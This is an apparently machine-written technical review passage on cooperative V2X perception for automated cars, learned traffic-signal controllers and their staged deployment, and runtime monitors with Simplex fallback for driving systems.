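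The survey *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025) reports that the benefit of combining views largely disappears on the DAIR-V2X dataset when delay exceeds 100 ms. Simple geometry gives a similar figure for a moving car. These tests usually count a detection as correct if the detected and true boxes share at least half of their combined area. A box for a car 4.5 metres long fails once it is 1.5 metres too far back, a distance the car covers in 108 ms at 50 km/h. But *DATA* (2025) describes a method with motion prediction that lost only 3.46% on the same dataset as delay grew from 100 to 500 ms. The 100 ms limit therefore seems to apply to data that has not been corrected for delay.

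### Sharing that did worse than driving alone

Yang and colleagues tested twelve sharing methods on DAIR-V2X while removing a random share of the features (up to 90%), delaying the data by 200 ms, and adding position and heading errors. They tested these faults first separately and then all together. The table shows five of the methods.

| Method | Ideal sharing | Loss | Delay | Pose error | All three |
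|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car alone | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| F-Cooper, sends all features | 49.8 | 43.2 | 42.6 | 38.5 | 29.3 |
| Where2comm, sends selected features | 67.7 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 48.9 | 38.0 |
| CoAlign, corrects poses | 68.7 | 54.7 | 54.1 | 59.0 | 40.8 |
| CoDynTrust, handles delayed data | 68.0 | 56.9 | 64.6 | 53.6 | 42.4 |
| Sparse2comm, their own method | 69.4 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 63.1 | 58.1 |

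With all three problems at once, every method except the paper's own did worse than a car without shared data. Results were better on V2V4Real, a dataset recorded by two real vehicles, where eight of the eleven older methods slightly outperformed a car without shared data.

This test was very hard because the heading errors had a standard deviation of 3°, and an error of that size shifts an object 50 metres away by 2.6 metres. A fixed roadside camera should have much smaller heading errors. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes its own test of delay and loss as a stress test rather than a calibrated model of a radio link, and the same caution applies here. Real losses also come in bursts, as on the 5G link.

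Part of Sparse2comm's advantage comes from training on damaged data. When Yang and colleagues retrained Where2comm with missing features and wrong poses, its score with all three problems rose from 38.0 to 45.5, which is better than a vehicle using only its own sensors. It still did worse than the single vehicle when predicted boxes had to overlap the true ones more closely. A team should at least train its model on the kinds of damage it expects before adopting a more complicated one.

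Wu and colleagues measured a real radio link between three cars and a roadside unit, using commercial radios for direct communication between vehicles, built to an older standard than 5G. They then scored each method with the measured link and with an unlimited one. In this table, each car receives data from all three partners.

| Method | Data per frame | Delivery time | Score, unlimited link | Score, measured link |
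|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107 s | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| V2X-ViT | 1.0 MB | 10 s | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 0.73 | 0.61 |

A single car with simple detectors scored between 0.18 and 0.24, so V2VNet's very large messages gave no clear benefit. V2VNet scored higher with the roadside unit alone (0.33) than with all three partners, because each additional sender slowed the others down. A single car with a stronger detector reached 0.38 without sharing, so a better on-board model may provide some of the improvement credited to cooperation.

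CoSDH scores well, but its 0.9 seconds is also too slow when a pedestrian steps out. Newer methods come closer to what a car needs. *Assemble the Puzzle* (2025) reports 45 ms from lidar scan to combined detection at a link rate of 1.6 Mbit/s, and its score fell by only 0.6 points when 30% of the packets were lost.

These tests don't measure pedestrian detection, which matters for the example car. Yang and colleagues used DAIR-V2X to test only car detection, and the first release of CooperScene also scores only car detection. Zhao and colleagues did include pedestrians, using another real dataset, V2X-Real. With sharing, their model scored 64.8 for vehicles but only 23.4 for pedestrians.

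A better detection score also doesn't guarantee safer driving, so Guo and colleagues had the systems drive in a simulator with roadside units along the route. Their percentages imply 19 test routes, and the table shows on how many of them the car collided.

| System | Undisturbed | Delay of 0.5–1 s | Pose error up to 0.6 m and 0.6° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car alone | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Raw data | 5 | 6 | 8 |
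| Features, F-Cooper | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Features, V2X-ViT | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Object lists | 5 | 7 | 6 |

A difference of one or two routes could easily be chance, so the ranking isn't reliable. The individual crashes are more informative. In one, where a pedestrian crossed from a hidden position, the car received the warning and stopped when the poses were correct, but with a pose error it placed the pedestrian wrongly, braked too late and hit them.

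### Ghosts from accurate reports

With object lists, the software must also decide whether two reports describe the same object. If it merges two pedestrians into one, a real person is missing from the combined list, and if it fails to merge two reports of one pedestrian, the list shows a nonexistent pedestrian next to the real one.

*Fusion or Confusion?* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025), a study with Toyota, found that the software detected ghosts, vehicles that did not exist, on a simulated highway even when sensors and positions were accurate. One cause was a rule that seemed sensible: two reports from the same sender must describe different objects. When the software matched the wrong report to a car, this rule stopped it from matching the correct one to the same car, so it recorded the correct report as an additional vehicle. Ghosts were most common at short range, where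 they are most likely to make a car brake.

In their 2026 study, satellite positioning errors with a standard deviation of 2 metres produced about one additional vehicle in every 50-metre band of distance. Adding sensor noise raised this to about four. The sensor noise was extreme, with a typical error of 2.5 metres for an object 50 metres away. Good lidar should be far more accurate, but a cheap roadside camera that estimates distance from a single image might not be.

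### Models from different makers

A model can use shared features only if it was trained to interpret them. According to *SimBEV2X*, performance drops sharply when participants use different networks to extract features. Even two cars from the same maker can have this problem if only one has received a new model. *Pragmatic Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception via Generative Communication Mechanism* (2025) presents a method for translating features between different models and reports an added delay of less than 100 ms. A car at 50 km/h can still travel up to 1.4 metres in that time.

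Object lists avoid this problem, but lists from different senders can still be mismatched. One maker may report the position of a vehicle's centre and another that of its rear bumper, and these points are more than 2 metres apart on an ordinary car. A confidence of 0.8 may also mean different things in two models. The team should therefore measure how often each type of sender is right at each confidence level.

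### The same error from several senders

Suppose the roadside camera mistakes a shadow for a cyclist and reports it to a passing van. The van adds the cyclist to its object list and broadcasts the list. Our car then receives reports of the cyclist from two senders and may treat this as confirmation, although both reports came from the same camera. If one report in ten were false, two independent reports would both be false about one time in a hundred, but a copied report would still be false one time in ten, however many vehicles repeated it.

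Positions suffer in the same way. Averaging two independent measurements with errors of 1 metre reduces the typical error to 0.71 metres. Averaging a measurement with its own copy leaves it at 1 metre, but the software believes it has improved. Covariance intersection is a cautious way of combining estimates when nobody knows how much they have in common. In one dimension, it calculates the combined variance P from

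1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

where w lies between 0 and 1. With two equal variances of 1, the result is 1 for any w, so a copy can't make the estimate look more certain. *Collaborative Localization for Micro Aerial Vehicles* (2019) uses this method for drones that have already exchanged estimates, and Mohammadisarab and colleagues use it for cars. The price is that it also ignores some of the real improvement when the measurements are independent.

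Covariance intersection doesn't help the receiver judge whether the cyclist exists. For that, the receiver should count the sensors that detected the cyclist instead of the senders that reported it, so each message has to name the sensor that made the original measurement and when. A simpler rule is that vehicles share only what their own sensors have detected. Even then, two cars running the same model may both mistake the same shadow for a cyclist, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between a camera and a radar.

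### False data from a valid sender

A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, as long as the cryptography remains sound. It does not show that the message is true. A roadside unit that has a broken sensor or is controlled by an attacker can sign a report of a pedestrian who isn't there.

Receivers can compare reports and distrust a sender that contradicts the others, but attackers can design false data to pass these checks. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, found that existing checks caught fewer than 13% of their attacks, which caused unnecessary braking in 75% of the simulated driving scenarios designed to provoke it. A new check caught between 58% and 84%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. That rate is too high for routine use of the check on its own, because if it ran ten times a second, it would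 raise a false alarm about every two seconds.

An attacker can also use consistency checks against honest participants. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) caused these checks to flag or suppress an honest vehicle in up to 88% of scenarios. A countermeasure reduced the attack's success rate by 35 to 100%, depending on the case.

Filtering can reduce performance even without an attacker. In a simulated test by Zhao and colleagues, random corruption of one partner's data lowered the score by 0.7 points, while two filters meant to exclude untrustworthy partners lowered it by 13 and 21 points. The corruption was unusually harmless because the simulation had many cars with overlapping views. Still, a team should measure what its filter discards in normal operation, and limit what any single sender can make the car do.

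### How far deployment has come

Most of this work is still research. Zhao and colleagues cite a measurement on a large real traffic corridor in which about 6% of vehicles were connected. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten nearby vehicles is connected would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%, and that vehicle may not share its sensor data. Roadside units are therefore a more dependable source of data for now. The US national plan sets a target of equipping a quarter of the signalised intersections in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028, with about $200 million in active grant-funded projects. The target does not require roadside cameras, however, because an equipped intersection might only broadcast the state of its signals.

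China is also still writing its rules. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, a standard for safety warnings sent by direct radio had reached the approval stage in November 2026. It would only be a recommendation, so makers would not have to install the radios. Recommended standards for roadside computers take effect in February 2027. *CoInfra* (2025) describes a real system of eight roadside units, built partly because earlier datasets had too little bad weather and too few units.

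### Rules for using shared data

The team has to decide whether shared data may only make the car more careful or may also make it less careful. Suppose anyone stepping out from behind the lorry would appear 15 metres ahead. The car could stop in that distance only if it passed at about 32 km/h or less. Slowing down gently for a 30-metre stretch adds roughly two seconds to the trip. A message that the area is clear could let the car stay at 50 km/h and save those two seconds, but if the message were wrong and someone stepped out, the car would hit them at about 46 km/h.

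Even if messages from other senders can only make the car more cautious, ghosts and false warnings will sometimes slow it unnecessarily. The team can limit the delay by choosing a mild response. After a warning about a hidden pedestrian, for example, the car could slow from 32 to 15 km/h, a speed from which it can stop in about 5 metres. If the warning was false, the trip would take about five seconds longer. Braking hard for something the car can't see is riskier, because the driver behind can't see it either. It makes sense only when the warning comes from a sender whose false-alarm rate the team has measured.

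At first, the example car should use shared data only to drive more cautiously. Clear-area messages from the roadside camera could later justify a higher speed, but only if the evidence for the camera is as strong as the evidence for the car's own pedestrian detector. To show with 95% confidence that the camera misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. Few junctions would provide that many quickly, and the result would apply only to the conditions in which the encounters took place.

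Shared data should also never delete an object that the car has detected itself. Guo and colleagues counted such deletions in the ten seconds before a driving violation. With delayed data, they found an average of 22 when participants shared raw data, between 7 and 17 when they shared features, and 0.1 when they shared object lists. A system that combines features can prevent these deletions by running the car's own detector separately and keeping everything it finds.

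Warnings need an expiry time, just as clear-area messages do. As a warning ages, the car should treat the object's position as less certain, and drop the warning once the possible error is too large to tell which lane the object is in. After a warning expires, the car should keep to the lower speed until its own sensors can see the area, because the radio link may have failed while a pedestrian was still in the road.

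Before release, the team should replay every recorded scene with and without the shared data, using delays and data losses measured at the real junction. If the car did worse with the shared data in any scene, the team should find out why.

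## Letting learned controllers run traffic signals and other city systems

The example car reads the junction's signal with its own camera, but a learned model may decide when that signal turns green. Signal controllers group movements that can run together, such as both directions of the main street, into phases, and give each phase a green. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, distinguish three kinds of control in use today. Fixed-time control follows plans that engineers worked out from past traffic for different times of day. Actuated control uses detectors to extend a green while cars keep arriving and to end it when no more arrive. Adaptive control continually recalculates the timings from measured or predicted traffic. Only about 4 to 5% of US signals are adaptive, according to an engineer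 quoted in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, and the equipment costs tens of thousands of dollars per junction.

### How a controller learns by trial and reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to more reward. The result is a policy, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. The controller that Kwesiga and colleagues built observes the number of cars in each lane and how long the current phases have been green. It then chooses which of eight pairs of compatible phases runs next. Its reward is

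r = −(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/300

where each d is the delay in seconds of one car near the junction. Before each choice, the software removes the options that would break the rules on minimum green, yellow time or phase order. This is known as action masking.

Training took place in a simulator. A policy trained on three traffic patterns stopped improving after about 1,250 simulated hours. That is 52 days of continuous trial and error, which no city would allow on a real street.

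The finished policies reduced average delay by 11 to 32%, depending on the traffic movement, compared with actuated control. This was a demanding comparison because the researchers had optimised the actuated timings for the same traffic. Reported gains are larger when the comparison is with fixed timing. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a simulation study in which the policy sets only the length of each green light, reports 46.3% less delay than fixed timing and 34.4% less than actuated control.

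### What a low average delay costs the side street

Suppose the main street has two lanes carrying a total of 1,800 cars an hour, and the side street has 60, or one a minute. The signal follows the rules in *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026), with at least 10 seconds of green per phase followed by 3 seconds of yellow. The shortest side-street green interrupts the main street for 16 seconds, including the yellow before and after it. Eight cars arrive on the main street in that time. If each lane releases a car every two seconds, the queue needs another 16 seconds to clear, so the interruption adds ½ × 8 × 32 = 128 car-seconds of delay.

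If the controller serves each side-street car immediately, it adds 128 car-seconds of delay per car served. If it waits for a second car, the first waits a minute on average, but the delay per car falls to (128 + 60)/2 = 94 car-seconds. Waiting for a third raises it to 103. The policy with the lowest total delay therefore holds the first driver until another arrives, and with random arrivals about one in twenty of these drivers waits more than three minutes. With 3,000 cars an hour on the main street, each interruption adds 640 car-seconds of delay. Total delay is then lowest if the controller waits for five cars to gather, which keeps the first driver waiting four minutes on average.

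Kwesiga and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect. On one traffic pattern that was not in the training data, two left turns with 60 cars an hour had slightly longer delays than under actuated control, while most busier movements improved.

Pedestrians do worse if the reward counts only vehicles. Letting someone cross then adds at least 128 car-seconds of delay and brings no reward, so training discourages crossings unless a rule requires them. According to Poudel, Wang and colleagues, in *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, most learned signal control has focused on vehicles. Their policy, which controls eight signals along one street, is trained on both vehicles and pedestrians.

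A better reward helps, for example one that counts pedestrians or squares each waiting time so that long waits weigh more. A hard limit is easier to verify, but a maximum green time does not always prevent long waits. The study with the 10-second minimum also sets a maximum green of 45 seconds. With four phases in a fixed order, nobody waits longer than 3 + 3 × 48 = 147 seconds for the next green. But if the controller can choose any phase next, it can alternate between the two busiest forever without any green exceeding 45 seconds. The team therefore needs an explicit limit on how long any waiting driver or pedestrian goes without a green.

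### The conflict monitor in the signal cabinet

A learned policy should send requests to an ordinary signal controller rather than switch the lamps itself. The controller enforces the minimum green, yellow and all-red times. North American cabinets also contain a conflict monitor, an independent device that measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps and compares the active greens with a stored list of movements that may run together. If two conflicting greens appear for about half a second, the monitor overrides the controller and makes the lamps flash red, which drivers must treat as a stop sign. The lamps usually keep flashing until a technician resets the monitor.

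As long as the monitor works and its list is correct, conflicting greens can't last longer than that half-second, however poor the policy is. Many monitors also detect a missing red or a yellow that is too short. The example car needs 28.7 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and at that speed it covers the distance in 2.1 seconds. If the yellow is shorter than that, the car could be too close to stop but too far away to reach the junction before red. The learned controller should therefore not set yellow times.

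Most of the harm a learned controller can do involves no conflicting greens, so the monitor doesn't react to it. A ten-minute red light is electrically normal, and so is a set of timings that jams the whole district. A green can also be too short for pedestrians. Someone who walks at 0.8 m/s needs 17.5 seconds to cross a 14-metre road, but the shortest green plus its yellow lasts only 13 seconds. Unless the controller has a separate minimum for pedestrians, that person would still be in the last lane when the cross traffic got its green.

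The monitor also checks only the lamps, so if the junction broadcasts its signal state by radio, the monitor will not detect an incorrect message. This is another reason for the car to treat the message as a second source.

### Dead and biased detectors

A broken detector often reports zero, which looks the same as an empty lane. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which a quarter delivered no data. The others were missing 29% of their measurements on average.

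In their simulation of 16 junctions in Hangzhou, the average trip took 398 seconds with 5% of lane detectors dead and 825 seconds with half of them dead. With fixed timing, which uses no detectors, it took 559 seconds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, also found that controllers using sensor data beat fixed timing when some data was missing but did worse when half was missing. In their simulation of Jinan, the average trip took 428 seconds with fixed timing. With a quarter of the sensor data missing, it took 343 seconds with the learned controller CoLight and 352 with MaxPressure, a rule that compares queues before and after the junction. With half missing, it took 699 and 1,060 seconds. Any controller that relies on detectors has this weakness, and MaxPressure, which involves no learning, did worse than CoLight.

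Li and colleagues propose software that estimates the missing data from the rest. With half the data missing, it made MaxPressure faster than fixed timing on three of five traffic datasets and about equal on a fourth. On the fifth, trips still took two and a half times as long as with fixed timing. Switching to a fixed plan when too many detectors fail is therefore a safer default. For a single dead detector, the controller can assume that a car is always waiting, which wastes some green time but still gives every driver a green light.

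Biased detectors are harder to handle because their data looks plausible. A camera that misses cyclists at night reports a count that is slightly low but looks ordinary, and the signal leaves those cyclists waiting. The team has to compare the camera's counts with manual counts, separately for each type of road user and at night.

### From the simulator to the street

*Sim2Signal* is also the most systematic test of how a policy performs outside its training simulator. Al Rafi and colleagues used a second simulator to stand in for the street and changed one thing at a time, including the sensors, the driving behaviour and the rules for switching phases. Delays in carrying out the policy's decisions did the most damage. The policy made a decision every 10 seconds, but its requests took effect 20 to 60 seconds later, after the queues had changed. Such delays can happen at signals that display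 a countdown before they change.

Methods that predicted the traffic at the moment of the change removed most of this loss, while training with the delay but without a prediction helped much less. The loss from stricter rules for switching phases also shrank reliably, most of all when software replaced each forbidden request with the policy's best permitted one. No remedy worked everywhere for differences in sensors, driving behaviour or the goal the controller is scored on, and with dead detectors even the best one often made performance worse. These results probably understate the difficulty, because the "street" was still a simulator, without pedestrians.

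Traffic also changes. When Kwesiga and colleagues trained a policy on one traffic pattern and tested it on a very different one, delays on the eastbound approach were longer than under actuated control. Training on three patterns largely solved the problem. A new school or a closed bridge can create a pattern missing from the training data, so the team should monitor how much current traffic differs from that data. AlphaGalileo's *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption* describes a policy trained for such events, but it too has run only in simulation.

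### Neighbours, lost links and false cars

A policy that works at one junction can cause congestion at the next. A 200-metre block holds about 28 cars per lane, and a 30-second green releases about 15, so two greens can fill the block if the next signal stays red. The queue then blocks the first junction. If both controllers react to the queue at once, they may keep overcorrecting, and the signal timings never stabilise. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (2025) lists coordination along a corridor among the open challenges. One precaution is to give each controller data on the space left in the next block and to forbid greens that would send cars into a full block.

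Some systems calculate timings centrally, so each signal cabinet needs instructions for when the link fails. Continuing with the last plan is fine for a few minutes, but a morning plan still running in the evening can cause long queues, so each plan should expire and the cabinet should then return to its own timetable. This change must not cut short a pedestrian crossing, and the cabinets' clocks must agree or the green waves between them break up. A policy can also run in the cabinet. *Traffic-R1* (2025) presents a language model for signal control that is small enough for phone-class chips, though cabinets still need a link to coordinate.

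Connected vehicles add another weakness because controllers may act on cars that don't exist. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which falsified vehicle data caused congestion. One false report can have a large effect while few cars are connected. If 6% of vehicles report their positions, as on the corridor mentioned earlier, a controller that scales up the reports treats each one as about 17 cars. Emergency vehicles have even more influence. CBS News' *Pilot program launched in Detroit to help first responders* (2026) describes a trial in which fire and ambulance vehicles contact signals before they arrive. Their requests need strong authentication, and ordinary vehicle reports should only be able to lengthen a green light within fixed limits.

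### Results on real streets

The AI systems with published results from real streets mostly predict traffic and optimise signal timings rather than learning by trial and reward. Surtrac in Pittsburgh, for example, calculates a schedule for the groups of vehicles approaching each junction, and Hangzhou's City Brain, described earlier, mainly predicts traffic.

Google's Green Light has even less authority. It models traffic from Google Maps data and recommends changes to existing signal plans, which city engineers can make in as little as five minutes, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). Axios' *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* (2025) reports small changes in Boston, which lengthened one green light by seven seconds and another nearby by three. Vancouver doesn't even give Google its current signal timings and can leave the program at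 60 days' notice, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026).

Two newer systems change the signals directly. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a controller that tracks road users, simulates traffic up to ten times a second and picks from a set of allowed plans. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that software in Beijing lengthens green lights by 1 to 15 seconds. The Boston figures below come from the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*.

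| City | Authority of the software | Junctions | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Advises engineers | 114 retimed, averages for the newest group | 13.5% less delay, 20% fewer unnecessary stops |
| San Anselmo | Picks from allowed plans | 1 | About 30% less time in traffic |
| Beijing | Lengthens greens | 13 of the 19 in use | Speed up about 21%, congestion index down about 19% |

None of these sources describes a comparison with similar junctions that kept their old timings, so the gains may be smaller than they look. Boston chose congested places, and a junction picked in a bad period tends to improve somewhat anyway. Its engineers also made 81 ordinary retimings in the same fiscal year and typically adjust signals more than 1,000 times a month. The traffic-data company INRIX did the evaluation, which is better than Google assessing its own product, but the evaluation doesn't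 show whether engineers could have achieved the same gains without Google's advice. Beijing's report compares the new system with fixed timing, so ordinary actuated control might have achieved part of the same gain.

The sources also contain no figures for crashes or pedestrian waiting times. A more convincing trial would switch the software on and off in alternate weeks at the same junctions and measure both average delay and the longest waits for drivers and pedestrians.

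Most evidence for reinforcement learning at traffic signals still comes from simulation. Li and colleagues ran a more realistic test, connecting roadside sensors, their recovery software and a commercial signal controller for 9.16 hours. The system produced a decision in 99.79% of 32,389 cycles, missing about 68, and never recommended anything outside the permitted plan. The test shows that the parts work together in real time, but it doesn't show that the system improves traffic.

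### Learned speed limits near Nashville

Reinforcement learning does set speed limits on a real freeway. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a system of 67 overhead signs on 17 miles of I-24. Every 30 seconds, a learned policy chooses a limit between 30 and 70 mph for each sign, to slow drivers gradually before they reach a queue.

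The researchers trained the policy with eight signs in a simulator and tested it there with 34. They added masking and fixed rules that override the policy, for example when a speed limit differs too much from the actual traffic speed. The policy then ran on live sensor data without controlling the signs. It took control on 8 March 2024, and the traffic centre's own software checked each limit before it was displayed.

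On signs with the standard 70 mph maximum, the rules left the policy's choice unchanged about 98% of the time. That average includes many quiet hours. In the eastbound afternoon peak, the rules overrode 13.4% of the policy's choices, compared with 2.5% over the whole day. A team that looks only at the daily average would miss that the policy needed correcting most often in heavy traffic.

The measurements also confirmed that real traffic data differed more from the simulated data than one real day differed from another. The policy kept working despite this, and the study is good evidence that a learned policy can operate within fixed rules. But it has no before-and-after figures for crashes or delay, so it does not yet show that the policy makes the road safer.

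The staged introduction and the record of overrides can be applied directly to traffic signals. The override rate may not be as low, because a poor speed limit is only one influence on drivers and they may ignore it, but they must stop at a red light.

### Giving the controller authority in steps

1. **Advice only.** The policy runs on live data while the existing controller operates the signals. Engineers compare the two, look at the longest waits and count how often the rules would have overridden the policy, with separate figures for peak hours. This stage should cover school terms, holidays and bad weather. It can't show how traffic would react to the policy's choices, so the next step has to be small.
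2. **Bounded changes.** The policy may lengthen or shorten greens by a few seconds, as in Boston and Beijing, but the order of phases stays fixed. Yellow times, pedestrian minimums and the longest permitted wait remain in the ordinary controller, where the policy can't change them.
3. **Local fallback.** The cabinet needs its own timetable before the first live change. Now the team tests it by cutting the central link, disconnecting detectors and sending false vehicle reports, including at rush hour and while people are crossing. The signals should return to the local plan within a cycle or two without anyone's help.
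4. **Wider authority.** The policy may choose the order of phases, first at one junction and later along a corridor. Each extension needs a comparison with well-tuned actuated control, because beating an old fixed plan proves little. If overrides or long waits rise above a limit set in advance, the junction automatically goes back to bounded changes.

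## Detecting trouble in operation and reaching a safe state

When a learned signal controller goes wrong, the signal cabinet can go back to a fixed timetable. A car moving at 50 km/h has no such default, so it has to detect that its model's output may be wrong and then act to lower the risk. The two tasks depend on each other because a car can tolerate many false alarms if it can respond mildly, but not if its only response is an abrupt stop.

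### What a runtime monitor can check

The simplest monitor compares measurements with the limits of the operational design domain. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) sets such limits for automated valet parking. It classes rain as heavy from 0.77 cm an hour, and its densest fog category covers visibility below 60 metres. Checking these values takes almost no computing, but each measurement needs a sensor. A limit such as "no standing water" is harder to enforce because detecting water probably takes another learned model. The monitor also misses anything that goes wrong while conditions are within the limits.

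Engineers should read any limits that software derives automatically. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also learned limits from simulated drives. If one of their rules uses the same units as their table, it allows driving above 56 km/h in very heavy rain when visibility is below 2.6 km but forbids it when visibility is better. This is probably an accident of the simulated sample.

Other monitors detect unfamiliar input, a sign of distribution shift. A version that needs little computation measures a few properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edge detail, and rejects images whose values were rare in training. More elaborate versions examine the signals inside the network. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) summarised these signals for a lidar detector as up to 3,200 numbers per frame. One method it tested compares each new frame with stored examples, but storing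 all 19,467 suitable training frames at 32 bits would take about 250 MB. A small trained network did better with 0.4 million weights, or less than 2 MB, and took 0.159 ms on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to extract the signals.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. A model can handle a strange scene well, and it can fail on a familiar one that a monitor for unfamiliar input would not flag.

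Uncertainty estimates target the model's errors more directly. The model's own confidence score needs no extra computation, but a missed pedestrian has no box in the output and so no score. Other methods run several models, or run one model several times with random parts switched off, and treat widely differing answers as a warning. Ten successive runs of a detector that takes 30 ms would use 300 ms of the 370 ms available for perception when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. Hodge and colleagues consider both methods insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation.

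A car can also compare its sensors or models. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) runs several different perception models side by side and excludes any whose results deviate too far from the rest. Each additional model may need as much computing as the first, which is hard to provide on a roadside pole. Comparing models also fails to catch errors they share. If three models each miss a pedestrian in 1% of frames independently, at least two miss the same pedestrian in only 0.03% of frames. If half of each model's misses occur because the pedestrian is barely visible to all three, the figure rises to about 0.5%. Comparing a camera with a lidar helps more than comparing two camera models, since the two sensors have different weaknesses.

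Physical plausibility checks use rules about how objects move. A pedestrian whose reported position jumps 3 metres in a tenth of a second would be moving at 108 km/h, so at least one of the positions must be wrong. Such rules take a few calculations per object and can run on the smallest device. However, they can't detect a pedestrian who never appeared in the object list. Rules that are too strict also reject true detections, such as a person who suddenly appears from behind a lorry.

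### How much current monitors catch

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a small model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. By a strict standard, the model was wrong on 20% of 2,212 synthetic images.

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Correct results rejected, as a share of all images |
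|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions (position and attitude) | 23% | 16% |
| Unfamiliar input (four image properties) | 20% | 15% |
| Signals inside the model | 20% | 7% |
| All three | 48% | 31% |

The monitors complement each other, but the model had correctly handled about three of every four images they rejected together. These figures are only a rough guide for cars, which encounter many kinds of object on a street instead of one runway.

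Dario and colleagues then corrupted the images in ways they had not used to set the monitors' limits. The image-property monitor rejected every image with medium defocus blur, including the 58% on which the model was right. It caught only 19% of errors under mild frosted-glass blur and 16% under medium, probably because this blur hardly changes the four properties. Under heavy noise, the model was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor of its internal signals caught only 6% of those errors.

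Hodge and colleagues describe the same weakness more generally, saying that detectors can do well on the kinds of unfamiliar data used to develop them and poorly on new kinds. A team should therefore leave some kinds of shift, such as one type of blur and one camera model, out of the tuning and report results on them separately.

Missed objects are especially hard to detect. Yatbaz and colleagues built a monitor to flag frames in which the lidar detector misses a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. About 15% of their test frames contained such a miss. When the monitor was set to catch 95% of these frames, it also flagged 76% of the others, so an alarm increased the probability of a miss only from 15% to 18%. The detector's own confidence scores predicted misses worse than guessing, probably because misses happen in crowded scenes, which usually also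 contain an object detected with high confidence.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) tests an alarm for a driving model that explains its plans in words. The alarm caught 79% of unsafe events under mild image noise, with false alarms on 4.1% of normal samples. But the test compared the model's response to each noisy image with its response to a clean copy, and a car on the road has no clean copy. The paper suggests comparing explanations from successive frames instead.

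### False alarms across a fleet

A monitor that checks 10 frames a second checks 36,000 an hour. If it raises one false alarm in 10,000 frames, each car has 3.6 false alarms an hour and a fleet of 3,000 cars has 10,800. If these alarms were divided evenly among Waymo's 70 or so remote assistants, each would get one every 23 seconds. Limiting each car to one false alarm in 1,000 hours would require a rate of no more than one in 36 million frames.

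Acting only after three alarms in a row would reduce false triggers, but false alarms come in groups, like lost radio messages, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.0001³, or 10⁻¹², and the whole fleet would have about one such event a year. If instead each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next frame, the 10,800 false alarms an hour form about 2,160 episodes that last five frames on average. About 64% of them last at least three frames, so the fleet would still have about 1,380 false triggers an hour.

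Yatbaz and colleagues' results also suggest that extra frames add little new information. A monitor gave a frame with a miss a higher score than a frame without one 69.4% of the time when it used two frames and 69.7% when it used eight, even though the frames were half a second apart. Waiting for three alarms also delays the response to real trouble by two frames, in which the car travels 2.8 metres.

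Combining monitors that fail for different reasons works better than duplicating one monitor. The team can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. If a weak alarm only makes the car slow from 50 to 40 km/h for five seconds, a false alarm adds about a second to the trip. Stopping should require stronger evidence, such as a missing lidar signal or two sensors that disagree about an object directly ahead.

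### The Simplex design

A monitor is of little use unless something reliable can take over. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple one that engineers have verified, and a rule for when to switch to the simple one.

The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent harm. Suppose the controller can only brake, at 6 m/s², and needs half a second from lidar scan to brake pressure. At 50 km/h, the car travels 6.9 metres in that half second and another 16.1 metres while braking, so it needs 23 metres to stop. If the rule runs ten times a second, the car can travel another 1.4 metres between checks, so the rule must switch when an obstacle that the model failed to detect is still 24.4 metres away. If the switch comes at 20 metres, the car hits the obstacle at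 about 22 km/h.

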